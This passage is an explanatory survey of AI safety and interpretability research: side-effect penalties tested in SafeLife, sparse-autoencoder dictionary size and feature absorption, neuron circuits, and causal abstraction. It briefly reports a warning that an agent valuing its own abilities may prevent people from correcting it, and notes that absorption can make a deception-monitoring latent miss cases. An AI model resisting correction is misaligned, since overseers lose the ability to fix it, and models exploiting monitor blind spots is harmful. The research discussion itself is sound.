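The main test of attainable utility preservation in a complicated environment, in 2020, used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life that Wainwright and Eckersley introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). The world is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and a live cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. The agent walks around the grid, creating or destroying cells for points. Green patterns earn it nothing and are often fragile, so a careless agent destroys them.

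The score for side effects measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. The evaluator's description therefore covers only damage to green cells. Wainwright and Eckersley say that training an agent directly on this score would be cheating, because the agent is meant to avoid side effects that nobody has listed.

The first attempt was a raw-cell penalty, which lowers the agent's reward for every cell that differs from its starting value, excluding the agent's goals and position. In levels where nothing changes by itself, this reduced side effects, though not to a safe level. In some other levels, *spawners* keep producing new live cells at random. This made the penalty fluctuate for reasons unrelated to the agent and gave the agent an incentive to destroy the spawners.

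In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) compared the raw-cell penalty with two versions of attainable utility preservation. SafeLife has billions of states, and an agent can't learn how to act on a separate random reward for each one, so the researchers used a much coarser auxiliary reward.

In the main version, an agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers trained an encoder to compress what it observed into a single number. That number, whatever it represented, was the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to maximise it, and another 3.9 million learning the real task with the penalty. The other version used a *random projection*, which shrinks the image and adds up its pixels with random weights.

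Three of the tasks had no spawners. The percentages compare each agent with one that had the same learning algorithm but no penalty.

| Task | Raw-cell penalty | One-number encoder | Random projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, fewer green cells | Few side effects, but less reward than the encoder | 28% of the side effects, slightly more reward | Slightly fewer side effects, same reward as the raw-cell penalty |
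| Remove red cells | Far fewer side effects than the encoder, but less reward | About 75% of the side effects, similar reward | No clear change in either |
| Create patterns, more green cells | Fewer side effects than the encoder, but less reward | 63% of the side effects, less reward | Slightly worse than the encoder on both |
| Create patterns near spawners | Usually no reward at all | 39% of the side effects, 111% of the reward | 52% of the side effects, same reward as the encoder |

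The raw-cell penalty, which uses the finest description, did best on side effects in two of the three static tasks. In a static task the agent causes every change, so counting changed cells gives nearly the same answer as the evaluator's score. The penalty's lower reward makes sense because it penalizes the agent for moving a crate even if the agent can easily move it back, although such a move hardly changes attainable utility. The raw-cell penalty was useless in the level with spawners.

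These results don't show that one number is a better level of description than hundreds of cells, because the penalties also used different baselines. The raw-cell penalty compared the world with its starting state, while attainable utility preservation compared each action with doing nothing at that step. A raw-cell penalty with that no-action baseline might have coped better with spawners. The two versions of attainable utility preservation aren't matched either. The encoder's penalty weight rose to 0.1 during training, but the listed settings give the random projection a weight of 0.001. The two rewards also have different scales, so it is hard to say which penalty was effectively stronger.

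### How many numbers the encoder needs

Turner and colleagues also varied the encoder on the easier pattern-creation task. They compressed the observations into 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers, and trained agents on 8, 16 or 32 levels, or on a new level every time. When the encoder produced more than one number, they combined the numbers into an auxiliary reward using random weights between 0 and 1.

For most numbers of levels, a larger encoding led to more side effects. The authors suggest that auxiliary rewards built from more numbers were harder to learn, so the agent probably had worse estimates of what it could achieve. The extra side effects may therefore have come from bad estimates rather than from the richer description, in which case they aren't evidence for coarse descriptions. Testing this would require giving every agent equally accurate estimates, for example by training longer on the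 harder rewards or by using worlds small enough for exact calculation.

The larger encodings in the sweep also weren't necessarily refinements of the smaller ones. The researchers trained each encoder separately, so a 16-number encoding may lose distinctions that a single-number encoding makes. The random weights then combined the 16 numbers into a single reward, so an agent with one auxiliary reward always had a penalty based on one number, however many the encoder produced.

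With a one-number encoder, task reward fell as the variety of levels increased, and the authors suspect that one number can't represent so many levels properly. When every level was new, the method could greatly reduce side effects without reducing reward if it used an encoding of 16 numbers. For each number of levels, even the worst penalty setting led to fewer side effects than no penalty.

Adding more auxiliary rewards made the agent safer in the 2019 grid worlds, but in SafeLife one worked well and more than two worked badly, which the authors couldn't explain. They also suspect that the penalty helped the agent learn the task itself, because the agent learned some tasks faster with the penalty. Some of the improvement may therefore have little to do with measuring side effects.

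### Later versions

Krakovna's later work starts from the idea that people care about side effects because they may want to do something else in the same place afterwards. Somebody may need the vase for a dinner party. Her method rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, but only tasks that would also have been achievable if the agent had done nothing. The agent therefore has no reason to stop a person from eating the last sandwich. In worlds without chance, the method is equivalent to relative reachability.

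Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, derive a similar objective from uncertainty about the true reward. The agent starts with a probability distribution D over possible true rewards, and at each step it has a probability p of learning which one is correct. Until then, its best policy is to maximise

(1 − p) E[R(s)] + p E[V_R(s)],

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. The averages are over D, and V_R(s) is the most value that the agent could obtain from state s if the true reward were R. The first term is the reward it expects now, and the second is its ability to do well once somebody corrects it.

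In this version, the weight on ability depends on how soon the agent expects a correction, so the designer doesn't have to find it by trial and error. But she still has to choose the distribution D. She could give each state an independent random reward, but that has all the problems of the vase table. A distribution in which people probably want intact vases and rarely care how shards lie gives a more sensible answer, but it contains the knowledge of human preferences that the original method tried to avoid. Turner and colleagues also warn that an agent that values its own abilities may prevent people from correcting it.

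More recent methods tend to let the designer choose what the penalty measures. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the penalty but replaces attainable utilities with scores from chosen evaluators, which may be smaller models or simple safety checks. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a similar term, with the ability to switch the agent off as one possible auxiliary goal. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) averages only the negative changes across several value functions, so gains in ability are not penalized.

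General impact penalties have rarely been used outside simple simulations. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) attributes this to the penalties' need for states that the agent can fully observe. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have studied side effects much more when evaluating language-model agents than when training them.

An alternative is to penalise one specific harm. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes language-model agents that do each other favours, some of which damage the work of an absent team. With a penalty for harming that team, the share of risky favours that did harm fell from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. The agents also granted fewer favours overall, 70.5 per cent instead of 77.5. Feedback about the later effects of their actions seemed to help them find safer ways to do a favour instead of refusing it.

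## How finely to divide a network's internal activity

The SafeLife encoder compressed a whole grid into one number, and the penalty worked even though nobody knew what the number represented. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, want to know what a network's activations represent, so they must first choose units for describing them. The full list of neuron activations is the microstate. Single neurons are the obvious units, but a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

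### More concepts than neurons

The usual explanation is *superposition*. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept is a direction (a pattern of activity across many neurons) and the directions overlap slightly.

Two neurons can represent three concepts in this way. Suppose the first concept sets the neurons to (1, 0), the second to (−0.5, 0.87) and the third to (−0.5, −0.87), three arrows 120 degrees apart. If only one concept is present at a time, the two numbers identify it. But the first neuron responds to all three concepts and has the same value for the second and third, so that neuron alone isn't enough to tell them apart. If all three concepts are present, the arrows cancel out, so superposition works only when few concepts are present at once.

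### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder looks for these directions. Its *encoder* takes a list of activations x and calculates a strength for each latent. Its *decoder* then tries to rebuild x from the strengths:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The matrices W and the constants b come from training. The function σ sets negative strengths to zero, so most latents are inactive on any one input. Each latent has a direction, which is one column of W_dec, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents in proportion to their strengths. Training minimises

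‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows with the number or strength of the active latents, and λ is its weight. Some versions have no penalty and keep only the k strongest latents. L0 is the average number of active latents per input, so a low L0 means a sparse description.

The total number of latents is the *dictionary size*. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to explain why it matters. Suppose a network represents circles, squares and triangles, each of which can be red, green or blue. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them, "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one.

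Both dictionaries can rebuild the activations perfectly. If the penalty counts active latents, the loss is 2λ with six latents and λ with nine, so training pushes toward nine if there is room for them. But anyone reading "blue square" would probably say colour and shape are the more basic units.

Both dictionaries also distinguish the same nine situations, so they describe the object in equal detail. But the larger dictionary's latents are more specific, because "blue square" covers one kind of object and "blue" covers three. A researcher who wants to know whether the network is representing blue has to check one latent in the smaller dictionary and three in the larger one.

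### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often has several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent. For example, a latent for mathematics may split into one for algebra and another for geometry. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B model with one latent for words that start with a capital "L" and another for those that start with a lowercase "l". This kind of splitting does little harm, because anyone who wants the broader category can combine the two.

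They also found a more troublesome kind, which they named *feature absorption*. One latent seemed to stand for "starts with S" and was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". The dictionary had a separate latent for "short", whose direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. The model could still identify "short" as starting with S, and the researchers traced this to the "short" latent. After they removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, switching the latent off no longer had much effect on the model's spelling.

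Absorption also occurred in a simulation where the true features were known. One feature was present in 25 per cent of inputs, and a second in 5 per cent, but only alongside the first, just as "short" always comes with "starts with S". With a separate latent for each feature, an average of 0.30 latents would be active per input. The autoencoder learned one latent for both features together and another for the first feature alone, which reduced the average to 0.25 with no loss of accuracy. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered them correctly.

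Because of absorption, a latent can appear to match a human concept but have unexpected exceptions. Someone using a deception latent to monitor a model could miss the cases that narrower latents had absorbed. Chanin and colleagues looked at hundreds of dictionaries and found absorption in every one, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. They concluded that changing the size or sparsity wouldn't be enough to fix the problem.

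### Moving latents between dictionaries

Researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true units. Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested whether dictionaries provide such a set, mainly using eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model.

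Their first method, *stitching*, moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If adding a latent reduces the reconstruction error, it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call it *novel*. If adding it increases the error, it probably duplicates information the smaller dictionary already had. They call it a *reconstruction* latent, and it can replace similar latents in the smaller dictionary.

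Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. For GPT-2, they treated a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Compared with the smallest dictionary, the second-smallest had 657 novel latents out of 1,536. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest dictionary was noticeably worse at rebuilding activations where that latent was active.

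Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete. But some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square". To investigate, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, a second sparse autoencoder, on the latent directions of the first. They used the dictionary with 49,152 latents and gave the meta-SAE 2,304 units, of which about four were active for each latent.

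A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into units for science, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital "E". The meta-SAE's units also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. To check whether the decompositions made sense, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five options. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. However, the four wrong options were random, so they may have been easy to rule out.

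Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a canonical set of units. They recommend trying several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task, but they don't offer a rule for predicting which one will.

The Einstein example is weaker evidence than it looks. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the latent directions. The parts are also associations that another famous German physicist would mostly share, so a network might need a separate unit for Einstein to distinguish him from Max Planck.

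### The case for atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the older hope in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They postulate that a network represents each input as a weighted sum of at most K directions from a fixed list of M, and that the strengths of those directions can be worked out from the sum. They call the directions on this list atomic features, or *atoms*. In symbols, f(x) = Az(x), where f(x) is the network's representation of the input x, the columns of A are the directions, and z(x) lists their strengths, nearly all of which are zero.

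Their first theorem establishes a strong form of uniqueness for the list, provided the inputs include every combination of K atoms in sufficiently varied strengths. Any other dictionary that describes every input exactly with K or fewer active units must have more than M units and need all K. A dictionary with fewer than M units must use at least 2K of them on some inputs.

The theorem doesn't rule out the nine-latent dictionary for the coloured shapes, because those inputs aren't rich. No object is both red and blue, and each colour is either fully present or absent. If colours could be pale or strong and shapes could be faint or sharp, one latent per colour-shape combination would no longer be enough. A pale blue, sharp square has a little of the "blue" direction and a lot of the "square" direction, but a "blue square" latent mixes them in fixed proportions.

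Peng and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't prove that atoms exist. Its conclusion is so strong that a sceptic could take it as a reason to doubt the postulate. Their second theorem, the *recovery principle*, makes the postulate easier to test. It says that a dictionary too small to hold all the atoms still recovers the most common ones, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which atom i is present, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common. A dictionary of size m recovers atom i if

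pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. The dictionary also needs the right sparsity and an error close to the lowest possible, and no atom may always come with another.

This guarantee is weak. If the prevalence of atoms falls with the square of their rank, making the dictionary four times larger only doubles the number of atoms it is guaranteed to recover. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees. A third theorem covers parent and child concepts, such as "pet" and "dog", where the child never appears without the parent. A large enough dictionary should have latents for both, so broad latents that disappear through splitting should eventually reappear.

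### Testing the atomic theory

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers for tasks like search. The team trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts.

The first prediction was that many latents in small dictionaries would reappear in all larger ones. Peng and colleagues counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73 per cent of the directions for the Gemini model and 69 per cent for the other model had a match in every larger dictionary.

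They also predicted that dictionaries trained on different texts would share latents, because some atoms are common in both sets. Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions matched, depending on which sets they compared. As a baseline, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. At most 15 per cent of its directions matched, and usually almost none did, so similarity between the texts doesn't explain the result.

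The last prediction was that parent latents would return. At every level of the hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, one of the two largest dictionary sizes recovered concepts best. The clearest example of a parent that disappeared and came back was "starts with a" in the Gemini model. The table shows, for each two-letter beginning, the share of inputs that activated the best latent for "a".

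| Latents in the dictionary | Active per input | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" have mostly replaced the parent latent. The parent returns in the largest dictionary, but that dictionary also had four times as many active latents per input. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries 128 active latents too, the dip disappeared. This is good evidence that too much sparsity causes splitting, and there is little evidence here that a larger dictionary alone repairs it.

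### What divides the two papers

Much of the evidence is compatible. Leask and colleagues asked how much of a larger dictionary is new, while Peng and colleagues asked how much of a smaller dictionary survives in a larger one. If 73 per cent of 4,096 latents survive in a dictionary of 131,072, they make up only about 2 per cent of it. Both groups also agree that small dictionaries leave things out.

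Survival at a similarity of 0.7 also doesn't show that a latent is an atom. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and equally strong, the direction for "blue square" has a similarity of 0.707 with each of them. All six latents in the small colour-and-shape dictionary could therefore have separate matches among the larger dictionary's nine, even though none of the nine represents a colour or shape on its own.

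Peng and colleagues partly address this by also comparing when latents are active. If the nine objects are equally common, the activity of "blue" has a correlation of only 0.5 with that of "blue square", below their threshold of 0.7. Under this stricter test, 60 per cent of the latents still matched for the Gemini model and 66 per cent for the other. Composite latents are therefore unlikely to explain most of the matches.

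Researchers disagree about which dictionary contains the parts and which contains the compounds. Leask and colleagues break down the latents of a large dictionary into units like those of a small one. Peng and colleagues instead break down a latent from the 4,096-latent dictionary into separate latents from the largest dictionary. The original latent responded to the word "transform", to electrical transformers and to the Transformers films. They call such a mixture a *molecule*.

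We can't choose between the two sets of directions by arithmetic alone, because we can often write either set in terms of the other. For example, "blue square" is "blue" plus "square". But averaging the three blue combinations gives "blue" plus a constant that is the same for every colour, so we can also build the colours from the combinations. Peng and colleagues treat the latents of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms, so they assume part of what they want to show.

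A difference in sparsity could explain why Leask and colleagues found so many compounds. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed in simulations that an autoencoder mixes correlated features if its L0 is lower than the number of features present. In one simulation, an average of 11 features were present but the autoencoder had an L0 of 5. It learned the wrong directions and had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true directions with the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Training therefore favours the wrong directions when L0 is too low, and researchers who compared the two dictionaries by error would discard the correct one.

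They then trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on two small language models. Signs of mixing rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and the latents were best at detecting known concepts at roughly the same L0. The GPT-2 dictionaries in the stitching experiments had an L0 between 35 and 44 at every size. GPT-2 Small is a smaller model, so a threshold of 200 may be too high for it, but these dictionaries could well have been too sparse.

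How sparsity is enforced may matter too. The GPT-2 dictionaries were trained with a sparsity penalty, so using fewer latents always reduced that part of the loss. Peng and colleagues instead set a maximum number of latents, and an autoencoder gains nothing by using fewer. But Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in dictionaries with a maximum, so a maximum alone isn't enough to prevent it.

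There may not be one correct L0 either. In the study of absorption, latents for first letters were cleanest when L0 was between about 25 and 100, well below 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found signs that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others in the same dictionary.

The two papers also studied different kinds of network activity. An embedding summarises a finished text, so a sum of topics plausibly describes it well. Leask and colleagues used a layer in the middle of a language model, where the activations at each word also have to support the prediction of the next one. Peng and colleagues leave such activations to future work. Repeating the stitching and meta-SAE experiments on GPT-2 with a much higher L0 would test whether the compounds remain, and would take fairly little compute.

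### Choosing a size by description length

Another approach is to prefer the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the activations. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending a network's activations to a friend in two parts: the decoder, and the strengths of the active latents for each input. The sender transmits the decoder only once, so with enough data its length hardly matters, and the strengths account for most of the total. For each active latent, the message must say which one it is and how strong it is. With D latents in the dictionary and B bits for each strength, the length is at most about

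L0 × (B + log₂ D).

A larger dictionary can reduce L0, but each active latent then takes more bits to identify. For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per word fragment. Sending all 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 fragments would take about 2,000 bits by the same formula. The paper's figure is 13,993, apparently because it multiplies B by log₂ D instead of adding them. With either figure, the 25,000-latent dictionary gives the shortest description, but it is the only one of the three that loses information.

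The criterion led to a sensible choice for images of handwritten digits. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared dictionaries with the same reconstruction error. The dictionary with the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes, which can be part of several digits. Latents in denser dictionaries represented small fragments, while those in sparser ones resembled whole digits from the training data.

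Description length can also discourage splitting where counting active latents would always favour it. Suppose features A and B are each present in 10 per cent of inputs. A dictionary can have one latent for each feature, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The table gives the average length of a message recording which latents are active, ignoring how strongly they are active.

| How often A and B occur together | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
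|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 9% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The three-latent dictionary has a lower L0 in both rows. Its description length is slightly higher when the features are independent, but much lower when they nearly always occur together.

For the coloured shapes, however, the result depends on how one encodes the message. Encoding each latent's state separately takes 5.5 bits with the six-latent dictionary and 4.5 with the nine-latent one, so the compounds score better on the criterion. A better code would use the fact that every object has exactly one colour and one shape. Both dictionaries then take log₂ 9, or 3.2 bits, and score equally.

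Researchers also have to decide how much error to allow, because description lengths are comparable only between dictionaries that are about equally accurate. If each strength is stored in 7 bits, the smallest of the eight GPT-2 dictionaries needs about 580 bits and the largest about 1,040, but the largest has less than half the error of the smallest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that, for the same reason, description length can't pick the best L0 for a dictionary of a given size.

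### Going back to neurons

Some recent work suggests that neurons may be better units than previously thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for *circuits*, small sets of units that account for a particular behaviour. One behaviour they studied was how Meta's Llama 3.1 8B continues "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. Circuits of about 200 neurons gave almost perfect results and were as small and accurate as those built from sparse autoencoders.

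In each layer, the network applies a nonlinear function to every neuron separately and then mixes the results. Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they used the values after the mixing. Using the values before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error. But verb agreement is a simple piece of grammar, so this result doesn't establish that neurons are good units for concepts like deception.

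In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many of the latents transcoders learn closely match single neurons. *Transcoders* resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. In the later layers of most models they tested, the latents that matched neurons accounted for roughly half of all latent activity.

They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. When they increased the size from about 32,000 latents to a million, the number of latents found in both members of a pair rose only from 9,800 to 22,000, so most of the million latents depended on the random start. The 22,000 shared latents are close in number to the neurons in the layer, if one counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

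This result weakens the hope that larger dictionaries will keep revealing stable atoms in language models. It doesn't refute the recovery principle, which guarantees only slow growth and requires the right sparsity. These transcoders had 64 active latents at every size, which may not have been the right sparsity. The result suggests that researchers should train a dictionary more than once before treating a latent as part of the network.

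Neurons have weaknesses too. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder latent's, but its weaker ones were harder to interpret. Neurons were also bad at representing specific phrases. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent responded most strongly to the right phrase about three quarters of the time, while the best neuron almost never did.

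An intermediate option is to use groups of neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched ten million texts for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that repeatedly influence the same predictions. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing the six changed most of these predictions substantially. The predictions hardly changed when the researchers instead removed all 86,016 neurons in those layers except these six and four others that rank among the most important for more than a fifth of all texts.

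Such groups explain only part of what the model does. For 10.3 per cent of new texts, at least one group accounted for the contribution of one or more layers to the prediction. The figure fell to 3.3 per cent when Shilov and colleagues required at least twelve layers.

The method still requires a choice of fineness, because its resolution setting determines whether it finds a few large groups or many small ones. Shilov and colleagues say that no single value suits every mechanism. They pooled the results of searches at six settings and found groups that any one setting would have missed.

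## Matching a network's activity to human concepts

After choosing neurons, latents or groups of neurons as units, a researcher still has to find out what the network does with them. A latent may be active whenever a text mentions debt, yet have no effect on the network's answer. *Causal abstraction* is a stricter standard than correlation. It requires a simple model, written in human concepts, to agree with the network even after a researcher changes corresponding values in both.

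### Two models that agree under intervention

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out the theory. The detailed model L has a variable for every neuron. The simple model H has only a few variables, such as "these two shapes are the same". An intervention fixes some variables at chosen values and lets the rest of the model run as usual. One map, τ, translates the state of the network into a state of the simple model, and another, ω, translates interventions. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

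τ(L after i) = H after ω(i).

In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the simple model.

In the simplest version, each variable of the simple model has its own group of neurons, the groups don't overlap, and the map leaves out any remaining neurons. Any such map breaks down into three steps: dropping some neurons, merging the rest into groups, and coarse-graining each group by merging the values that count as the same.

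Geiger and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo to explain how coarse a description should be. Suppose a bird has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a crimson target. Calling crimson the cause is misleading because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too, so "red" is the better description. If the bird pecked harder at crimson and we wanted to explain how hard it pecks, we would need the finer description.

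### Swapping a value

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. A researcher suspects that it first adds x and y to get a subtotal S, then adds z. Correct answers can't confirm this, because every order of adding gives the same total. An *interchange intervention* is a better test:

1. Run the network on a source input, say (4, 6, 5), and record the neurons that supposedly hold S. If the hypothesis is right, they represent 10.
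2. Run it on a base input, say (1, 2, 3), but replace the activity of those neurons with the recorded values.
3. Make the same change in the simple model, which gives 10 + 3 = 13, and check whether the network also outputs 13.

The table shows three networks that add correctly, each with two neurons in its middle layer. P and Q output the sum of their neurons, and R outputs the average.

| Network | First neuron | Second neuron | Output after swapping the first | Output after swapping the second |
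|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | x + y | z | 13 | 8 |
| Q | x | y + z | 9 | 12 |
| R | x + y + 3z | x + y − z | 12.5 | 8.5 |

P passes if S corresponds to its first neuron. Q fails because it never calculates x + y. R also fails when we swap single neurons, but it contains the subtotal, spread across both neurons. If h₁ and h₂ are the neurons' activations, then S = (h₁ + 3h₂)/4 and z = (h₁ − h₂)/4. We can translate the activations into S and z, replace S with 10, and translate back. The activations become 19 and 7, and their average is 13.

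*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps for which the network and the simple model give the same output. Researchers usually estimate it from a sample, because the number of swaps grows quickly. For example, Geiger and colleagues describe a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Three shapes already give 81 possible inputs and 531,441 ways to choose a base input and the two inputs that supply the swapped-in results for its pairs.

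Trained networks tend to be more like R than P. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with a network trained on the pairs task. The researchers found no groups of neurons that matched the obvious algorithm (compare each pair, then compare the results), but did find a match after rotating the space of activations.

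### Too many explanations

A fourth network might hold x, y and z in three neurons and add them in one step. If we swap the first two neurons, the output is 4 + 6 + 3 = 13, as it should be if the network adds x and y first. If we swap the last two, the output is 1 + 6 + 5 = 12, as it should be if the network adds y and z first. Both algorithms pass every possible test of this kind, though the network doesn't calculate either subtotal as a separate step.

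*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looks for such cases in networks small enough to search thoroughly. Its main example is a network that calculates XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They first looked for circuits, by removing neurons and connections in every possible combination. They found 85 circuits that still calculated XOR perfectly. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". Each label had to fit the neuron's activity and follow from the labels of the neurons feeding into it. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent labellings each, and 45,543 in total.

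Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Though fewer, these matches are a more serious problem for causal abstraction than the 45,543 labellings, which had to fit only the circuits' normal activity, without any swaps.

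The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of networks had exactly one match. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

Some of these explanations may conflict less than one would think from the numbers. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they involve different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different places. By this definition, "x and y first" and "y and z first" are incompatible explanations of the network that adds in one step, but both are accurate coarse descriptions of it, and neither refines the other. Either one works for predicting the output, but the conflict matters to someone deciding which neurons to monitor, because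 the explanations point to different ones.

XOR also allows unusually many explanations, because it has only four possible inputs apart from noise. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A richer task may therefore rule out more of them. But they also trained a somewhat larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can search a large language model this way, so it is unclear how many explanations such a model would have.

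### When the map does the computing

The translation that revealed the subtotal in network R was linear, meaning that it only multiplied activations by constants and added them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the translation can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

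- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- For every layer and every possible output, some activations of that layer lead to that output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the order in which the algorithm calculates them.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The theorem covers interventions that use values arising from actual inputs, as interchange interventions do.

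The second assumption helps explain why the result holds. If every input produces a unique pattern of activity, a translation can work like a lookup table, assigning each pattern the value the algorithm would calculate for that input. After a swap, it selects activations that lead to the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The match is perfect, but the translation is doing the algorithm's calculations. This method fails on network Q because (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) produce the same activations, so no translation can tell from them whether the algorithm calculated 1 + 2 or 1 + 3.

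Language models probably come close to meeting the second assumption. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers, the usual kind of language model, almost surely meet it before training if their activations have unlimited precision. The third assumption can fail in theory, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models can produce all their outputs in practice.

The theorem about lookup tables might not matter if nobody could find the translations, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn them. On a numerical version of the pairs task, they reached over 80 per cent interchange accuracy with a network whose weights were still random, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because a random network can't do the task and so violates the fifth assumption.

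They found the same problem in language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences with the right name. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible enough translation, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size. After training, only the two larger models could do the task.

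In practice, fitting an arbitrary algorithm is harder than the theorem suggests. One of the three algorithms for the pairs task, which copies the first object and then calculates the answer in one step, stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy with every kind of translation. Sutter and colleagues think their translation network was too small to find the match. Still, the results for random networks show that high interchange accuracy alone is poor evidence that a network uses a given algorithm.

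Researchers who match a network's activity to human concepts face the *non-linear representation dilemma*. If they allow only linear translations between the two, they may miss concepts that the network encodes in other ways, but if they allow any translation, they can find almost any algorithm they look for.

### Which maps to allow

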